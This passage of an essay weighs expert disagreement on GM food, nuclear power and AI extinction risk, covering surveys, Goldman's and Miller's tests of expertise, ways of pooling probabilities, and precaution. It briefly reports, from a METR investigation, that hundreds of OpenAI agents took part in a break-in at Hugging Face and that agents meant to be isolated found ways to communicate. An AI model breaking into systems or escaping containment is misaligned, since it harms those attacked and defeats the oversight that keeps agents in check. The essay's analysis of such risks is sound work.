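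This is also why an alarming incident doesn't settle the question. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in is evidence that AI agents can work together on something they recognise as outside their task, but it doesn't measure the risk of extinction. Rasmussen's team could use the failure rate of a valve to estimate a meltdown rate because its event trees connected the two. No agreed event tree connects a break-in to human extinction, so a sceptic and a pessimist can both accept METR's findings and keep very different estimates of the risk.

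It is also unclear whose opinion about AI should count. The choice of experts hardly matters for GM food, because large majorities in every discipline called it safe. AI researchers' views differ much more by occupation. The table shows average agreement in Field's survey, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
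| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The groups from safety research and industry were small, so the exact scores mean little. But the last row suggests that the disagreement is partly technical. Safety researchers were more inclined to think that today's methods could lead to artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists. People who doubt this have less reason to worry about a catastrophe soon.

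Choosing the people closest to the subject might not help. O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological research that predicts those closest to a technology are *less* certain about it than those one step removed. GM food doesn't fit that pattern, since support was highest among working biomedical scientists with doctorates. For AI, it isn't clear whether "closest" means the people who build it or the people who study its dangers.

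Whether researchers are independent of industry probably explains little of their disagreement over extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. But Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article about the same survey, reports that about 3% of both university and industry researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In the survey of AI authors, the two groups had the same median estimate for extinction or disempowerment.

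Industry matters more through its control of the evidence, as it does with GM crops. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It says its report discloses any cuts by OpenAI that were important to the conclusions. It also admits that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its findings. Such access is much better than none, but outsiders can't check the findings as they could check a published feeding trial.

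Vague questions can make experts seem further apart than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts even a global collapse of democracy and civil rights as a catastrophe, according to the University of Queensland (2026). The five risks that stayed above 10% with precautions include environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. A person could accept those figures and still think extinction almost impossible.

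Vague wording can also hide disagreement, as it did in the 2023 statement on extinction. Precise wording does not guarantee agreement, however. The 2022 tournament defined its events carefully, but specialists and superforecasters still gave very different forecasts.

### Asilomar and the age of the field

One objection to this comparison is that the technologies are at different stages of development. Experts on genetic engineering and nuclear power also disagreed when those technologies were new. Perhaps AI is just an immature field, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and its experts only need time to reach agreement.

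The early history of genetic engineering is a test case for what makes expert agreement stronger or weaker. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. The committee asked researchers to pause certain experiments and called for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) came out that June.

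In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe how the organisers drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day. In the final session, participants debated it section by section, proposed changes and voted by a show of hands. They disagreed in particular about how to assess the risks and what to do about them. But an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead under conditions that minimised the risk. They were almost unanimous that every experiment needed adequate containment, both physical (such as secure laboratories) and biological (such as bacteria that struggle to survive outside one).

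The Asilomar scientists agreed on precautions before they agreed on the size of the danger. Many AI researchers are in a similar position, since 70% want safety research prioritized more while their estimates of the risk range from 0% to 100%.

The near-unanimity at Asilomar is somewhat weaker evidence of expert agreement than it appears. Of the 155 participants, 21 were journalists. The organisers limited attendance, and they invited some scientists who were doing this research or thinking of starting it, and so had a reason to want it to resume. A public vote after days of discussion also puts more pressure on dissenters than an anonymous questionnaire does.

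The conference supports the objection only in part. It shows that experts can disagree at first about the risks of a new technology and that scientific bodies can later agree about some of its products. But the participants were discussing laboratory work, mostly with bacteria and viruses, not GM food. The technique had no practical applications yet, and US farmers only began growing GM soybean and maize 21 years later. So the 1975 votes can't show how far experts disagreed about the claim that the National Academies accepted in 2016.

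Time alone doesn't produce agreement either. Scientists have studied radiation for much longer than GM crops and still dispute the effects of low doses. Agreement on GM food grew because researchers tested the crops and millions of people ate them. For AI, Grace and colleagues found that the middle half of the estimates for "future AI advances" spanned 19 points in both 2022 and 2023. One year is too short to prove much, and only 149 people answered that question in 2022. To reach agreement, AI researchers will have to collect evidence about the steps that could lead to a disaster, since they can't learn from repeated extinctions.

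Even if AI experts come to agree, we can't predict from the history of GM crops what they will agree on. The evidence about GM crops turned out to be reassuring, but the evidence about AI might not.

Biologists could test whether a weakened strain of bacteria survived outside the laboratory before they relied on it for containment. AI developers also rely on containment when they test agents, but according to METR, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate.

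## Whether to defer to experts who disagree

Most people can't run a feeding trial, estimate a radiation dose or test how an AI agent behaves when unmonitored, so they have to rely on specialists' judgement. That is fairly easy when the specialists agree, but much harder when one puts the chance of human extinction at 0.1% and another at 50%.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two specialists who contradict each other. The layperson knows too little to judge the subject directly but can learn about the specialists. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence, which apply to the three technologies roughly as follows.

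| Evidence | Health effects of GM food | Harm from nuclear power | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments on each side | Mostly about data that outsiders can look up | The same, though low doses require difficult statistics | Mostly about systems that don't exist yet |
| Agreement of other experts | Large majority | Broad on observed harm | Very little |
| Qualifications and reputation | Established fields such as toxicology | Established fields such as epidemiology | No recognised qualification |
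| Interests and biases | Companies and campaigners | Companies and campaigners | Companies, and groups that raise money to prevent disaster |
| Past record | Decades of use | Decades of use, but few severe accidents | Short-range forecasts only |

The experts' arguments are of limited help to a layperson, who can't check many of the premises. Goldman thinks a layperson can still watch how the debate goes. If one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more, though a polished debater can give the same impression. On GM food this test favours the majority, since other researchers answered Séralini's tumour study with a larger trial. On AI it favours neither side, since LeCun and Russell each have a reply to the other, and in the eight-week debate of 2023 both sides could state the opposing case accurately.

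Reputation isn't enough to decide which experts to defer to, either. The three scientists who shared the Turing Award for neural networks are split two to one on AI catastrophic risk, and they won the award for making the technology work, not for predicting its effects.

Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to give extra weight to GM research that companies didn't pay for. It is harder to tell how interests affect what experts say about AI. A chief executive who says that AI might kill everyone seems to be speaking against the company's interest, but the warning also makes the product sound powerful.

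Goldman suspects that an expert's past record may be the best evidence of all. Non-experts can check some of that record themselves, because some claims become easy to check with time. Today only someone with astronomical training can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns the trust of people who know no astronomy.

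Regulators who approved GM soybeans in the 1990s were in effect predicting that the beans wouldn't make people ill, and disease statistics now provide a rough check on that prediction. Nuclear forecasts can be checked by counting reactor meltdowns, which have been three to five times as common as Rasmussen's team estimated. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

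### Why copied opinions add little

A view does not always become more credible when more experts hold it. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule, which determines how far new evidence should change a belief. The strength of evidence is the chance of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

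Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her endorsement is then 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A layperson who began with even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%. If an equally good colleague investigates independently and also endorses the claim, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the colleague copies her, he will agree whether the claim is true or false, so the probability stays at 80%.

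Even a colleague who copies her only some of the time may add no evidence. His agreement supports her view only if he is more likely to agree when she is right than when she is wrong. If he agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by about 1.2, raising the probability from 80% to 83%.

So most of the AAAS members who called GM food safe probably added little evidence to what the toxicologists had already found. Their agreement was further evidence only if they would have noticed bad work by the toxicologists and objected to it.

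Even a single expert's estimate can include other experts' views, as Hinton's does. According to the If Anyone Builds It website, his independent assessment is that AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone. In public he usually says 10–20%, and he has explained that this figure allows for the views of people who are less worried. That adjustment is modest and sensible, but anyone who averages his public figure with his colleagues' estimates counts the colleagues' views twice.

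### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that independence can't be all that makes experts' agreement trustworthy. Scientists who criticise each other's work and divide up the labour depend heavily on one another, yet they often reach better-founded conclusions than they would alone. Miller instead asks whether a consensus is best explained by the experts' knowledge or by luck, a shared bias or convenience.

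One of Miller's examples of convenience is a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation, which concealed major disagreements among its geneticists about safe doses. According to John Beatty, whose research Miller cites, the geneticists worried that if they looked divided, physicists would claim the subject for themselves. They also believed that the public couldn't cope well with uncertainty.

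Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions hold together, each of them a matter of degree:

1. The experts share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by the claim.
2. Several different lines of evidence appear to support it, and nobody is ignoring evidence against it.
3. The people who agree are socially diverse, including in who pays them.

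A trustworthy consensus needs different people as well as different kinds of evidence. Miller imagines that chemists and epidemiologists all find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded every study. Even different people can make the same mistake for different reasons. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. An influential paper seemed to have ruled out bacteria, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies profited from antacids that patients had to keep taking.

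The National Academies' finding on GM food is based on varied evidence, but the sources of that evidence are less diverse, since companies did much of the safety research. The evidence on radiation is consistent at high doses but inconclusive at low ones.

The 2023 statement on extinction from AI does not clearly meet the requirement of shared meaning, because "global priority" can be interpreted in several ways. In Miller's example, governments could agree on a 1994 United Nations document on population partly because terms such as "women's empowerment" were similarly open to interpretation. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament may also have been too alike, since many of the experts there had links to effective altruism.

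### A threshold of 95%

The philosopher Peter Vickers thinks outsiders shouldn't try to assess the scientific evidence at all. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he proposes a simpler test, which is whether at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call a claim a "scientific fact". He thinks a claim that passes will last as long as science does, and he says no such claim has ever been overturned. A claim that fails the test may still be true.

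Vickers then helped to develop a quick way of measuring agreement, described in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024). Scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, 20,085 in all, received an email, nearly always from someone at their own institution. The email linked to one statement, with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The response rate was 34%, more than twice that of the survey of AI authors.

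Of those who replied, 93.2% agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. So even a claim that hardly any virologist would dispute fell short of 95% agreement. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 people to reply and about 89% among the 2,302 who replied later, which suggests that those who never replied might have agreed even less.

The wording seems to explain part of the shortfall. Only 78% agreed at CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution. When the team asked again with a Spanish sentence that avoided "beyond reasonable doubt", more than 99% of the 143 people who replied agreed. Vickers and colleagues therefore recommend comparing later surveys with a baseline of about 93% instead of requiring a fixed percentage. C-SCOPE, a centre at Durham University, now runs a worldwide network for such surveys.

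The 88% of AAAS members who called GM food safe come close to this baseline, but Pew asked a different kind of question and surveyed only Americans. Nobody seems to have asked scientists to compare nuclear power with coal in this way. A claim about that comparison might well meet the baseline, but one about the effects of 1 mSv of radiation surely wouldn't.

No estimate of the extinction risk from AI, including the claim that it is negligible, has close to the level of expert agreement that Vickers requires. At most a quarter of the AI authors put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 1%. A layperson who followed Vickers strictly could not use expert opinion to justify either alarm or reassurance.

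His method also doesn't solve the problem of copying. In the COVID-19 survey, 93.5% of physicists agreed with the statement, and few of them can have studied the virus. Vickers and colleagues argue that broad samples are harder to accuse of cherry-picking, and that scientists constantly make reasonable judgements about work they haven't checked. Broad samples work best when a subject has specialists whose findings everyone else can rely on, and it isn't clear that AI extinction has any.

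### Three ways to follow the group

Suppose a layperson defers to AI experts as a group, and five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.4%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The group's estimate depends on how the layperson combines these five estimates.

| Method | Group estimate | Group estimate if the lowest answer were 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 1.0% |

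To get the geometric mean of odds, one turns each probability into odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't. A 5% probability becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1 to 19. One then multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root. The result is about 0.026, or 1 to 38, which is a probability of 2.6%.

People who run surveys and forecasting tournaments usually report the median, which takes no account of how extreme the outer answers are.

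The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends taking the mean of experts' probabilities. The mean suits a layperson who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. If one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says the chance is practically zero, the mean is 25%, and it would be wise to take another route. The geometric mean can be tiny in such a case.

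Another forum post, *Aggregating forecasts*, supports the geometric mean of odds, citing theoretical work by Allard and colleagues and empirical work by Satopää and colleagues. The method's main theoretical attraction is that if new evidence doubles each expert's odds, the group's odds also double. This isn't generally true of the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Doubling the odds of a 19.1% probability gives 32%, but the arithmetic mean of the five updated estimates is only 25%. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also shift weight towards the experts who expected it, which removes the discrepancy.

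The geometric mean has a serious drawback for AI, because a single answer of 0% makes the group's estimate 0%, and some of the AI authors did answer 0%. The tests that favour it used questions that have since been settled, so they don't show which method is best for estimating the risk of extinction.

Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* is a book about such choices. They hardly matter when experts are close together, since five estimates between 4% and 6% give about 5% by any of these methods. When estimates are as far apart as those about AI, no one can follow the experts without first deciding how to treat the extremes.

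### Four responses to the disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor would ignore experts' estimates of the probability of AI extinction (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk from a large asteroid by combining physics with the record of small impacts. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a record of similar events nor a tested theory. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. Averaging the estimates wouldn't remove a bias that most forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect there is one, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it.

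They also argue that legitimacy requires a government to explain its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not an explanation.

They also don't think a good record elsewhere would help. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast separate sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which was better on a common scoring rule. That overstates the difficulty, because one could test forecasters mainly on rare events. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 2,000 events whose average chance was 0.5%, about 10 would happen instead of the expected 20, and the error would probably show. But nobody can find 2,000 events that resemble human extinction, so the objection still holds for forecasts of extinction.

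Narayanan and Kapoor weaken their position by saying that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay replied that someone who thinks the risk can't be estimated shouldn't be confident about what raises it. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer in their advice to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

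Katja Grace draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. She thinks the survey at least shows that not everyone in AI is confident the technology is safe. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she adds that the forecasts are often a better reason to do urgent, dedicated analysis than to act on the exact numbers.

One objection is that dissent alone doesn't rule out confidence. In Pew's survey, 11% of AAAS members called GM food unsafe, but that is no reason for everyone else to doubt its safety. The other 88% can point to decades of evidence, though, while AI researchers who give extinction no chance have nothing similar to point to. Grace's conclusion therefore holds, but it is modest, because "not known to be safe" is compatible with a risk of one in ten thousand.

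Yudkowsky and Soares think the disagreement shows that the field is immature, and recommend that people judge the arguments themselves. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they say immaturity is usually reassuring, since physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb. They think AI is different because developers "grow" systems by training them, without understanding how they work inside. A better comparison, they say, would be physicists who argued over basic principles while setting off larger and larger explosions.

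This is a fair reason not to take comfort from the lack of consensus. It is less useful as advice to a layperson, because someone who could judge the arguments reliably wouldn't need experts. The participants in the 2023 debate studied the arguments for weeks and stayed about as far apart as before. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the sceptics offer little counterargument, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons LeCun has given.

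Perhaps nobody is an expert on whether AI will cause human extinction. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes, that no established field studies when AI will transform the world. AI researchers are trained to improve AI systems, not to forecast their effects on society. His point applies at least as well to extinction, which also depends on how governments, companies and armies would react.

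Goldman's definition of an expert supports Karnofsky. In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. Being somewhat better informed than the public isn't enough. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and how others have interpreted it. Some people are clearly experts on extinction from AI in the weaker sense, but nobody can tell yet whether anyone is an expert in the strong sense.

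Even when experts disagree about the overall risk of an AI catastrophe, some opinions are better than others, because parts of the question have their own experts. Computer scientists can judge whether an AI agent hides what it is doing, and virologists can judge how much help a novice would need to make a dangerous virus. A layperson can defer to each group on its own part and remain unsure about the overall risk.

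### Precaution without agreement

Governments can follow experts instead of the public only if the experts share a judgement. AI experts don't share one about extinction, so the argument from consistency fails in its usual form. This doesn't mean governments should wait for experts to agree before acting.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk. (These numbers are invented too.) The rule's expected benefit is the probability of the catastrophe × 0.1 × $10 trillion. For an expert who puts the probability at 5%, this comes to $50 billion. If the rule costs less than that, the expert should support it. Applied to the same five experts as before, the calculation gives these results:

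| Cost of the rule | Probability at which it breaks even | Experts who should support it | Ways of combining the estimates that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 4 of 5 | All three |
| $10 billion | 1% | 3 of 5 | All three |
| $100 billion | 10% | 2 of 5 | Only the mean |

The $10 billion rule is worth having however one combines the estimates, even though the highest is 7,000 times the lowest. The $100 billion rule is less clearly worth having, and the disagreement matters to that decision.

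The experts do have to agree that the rule would reduce the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely, a higher estimate of the danger strengthens the case for rejecting the restrictions.

The calculation also goes wrong when the loss is enormous. If extinction counts as a loss of $10,000 trillion, the $100 billion rule breaks even at a probability of 0.01%, the least worried expert's estimate. If the loss is set higher still, almost any precaution against extinction passes, however costly, so the calculation can't help a government choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward would be infinite.

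Opponents of GM crops and nuclear power could have used the same arithmetic. In 1996 nobody could have ruled out a 1% chance that GM food would do $10 trillion of harm over the following decades. That is an expected loss of $100 billion, which would have justified any ban that cost less.

The argument fails for nuclear power once one counts the harm a ban would have done. Reactors had generated about 97,000 TWh by 2021. At 24.6 deaths per TWh, coal plants would have killed about 2.4 million people to produce the same electricity, roughly 25 times Greenpeace's figure for Chernobyl. A ban that led countries to burn coal instead would have made sense only if the accidents it prevented were expected to kill more than 2.4 million people.

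GM crops are a harder case. Farmers would have sprayed more insecticide without Bt maize and cotton, but the National Academies committee found no sign that GM crops had made US yields rise faster. Delaying the crops until researchers had done more tests might therefore have done fairly little harm, and might have been the better choice. People who want precautions against AI should concede this. But the same reasoning doesn't justify keeping a ban after decades of evidence have made the feared harm seem much less likely. The scientists who called for a pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974 agreed the next year on conditions for restarting most of it.

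The harms of caution should count in decisions about AI as well. If AI would speed up medical research, people could die because of a delay, and a country that slowed down alone might only let a less careful one take the lead.

### The same rule for all three technologies

If "follow the experts" won't do as a consistent rule, neither will "better safe than sorry", since replacing reactors with coal plants wouldn't be safe. Something like this could apply to all three technologies:

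- Accept a claim when the relevant specialists agree on it for reasons that outsiders can check, and don't stretch it to cover other claims.
- When they don't agree, consider the whole range of estimates, and don't treat missing proof of danger as proof of safety.
- Count the harm that a precaution does as well as the harm it prevents.
- Say beforehand what evidence would justify relaxing or tightening the precaution.
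- Leave questions of value to voters.

For GM crops, the rule means accepting that crops already tested are as safe to eat as conventional ones, while still testing new traits. Voters could reasonably demand labels anyway. For nuclear power, opponents would have to admit that it has been far safer than coal, and supporters that this doesn't settle whether to build more plants. On AI, nobody could present the 5% estimate as a scientific finding, or cite LeCun as proof that there is no danger. Cheap measures such as reporting incidents and letting outsiders test new systems would be easy to justify, but very expensive ones would need good evidence that they work.

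One way to test a rule is to apply it to another technology. The October 2025 statement would lift its ban on superintelligence only with both scientific consensus and strong public support. Under the same conditions, GM food would arguably have stayed off the US market in 2014, when only 37% of the public called it safe. Someone who signed the statement and is happy to eat GM maize needs to explain the difference. A good explanation is that regulators could take a harmful crop off the market, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction. But that explanation depends on how bad and how permanent the worst outcome would be, not on deference to experts.

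A similar test of consistency applies to people who oppose any precaution on AI until someone proves it is dangerous. Few of them would let a company start a new type of reactor without a safety analysis just because no reactor of that type had ever melted down.
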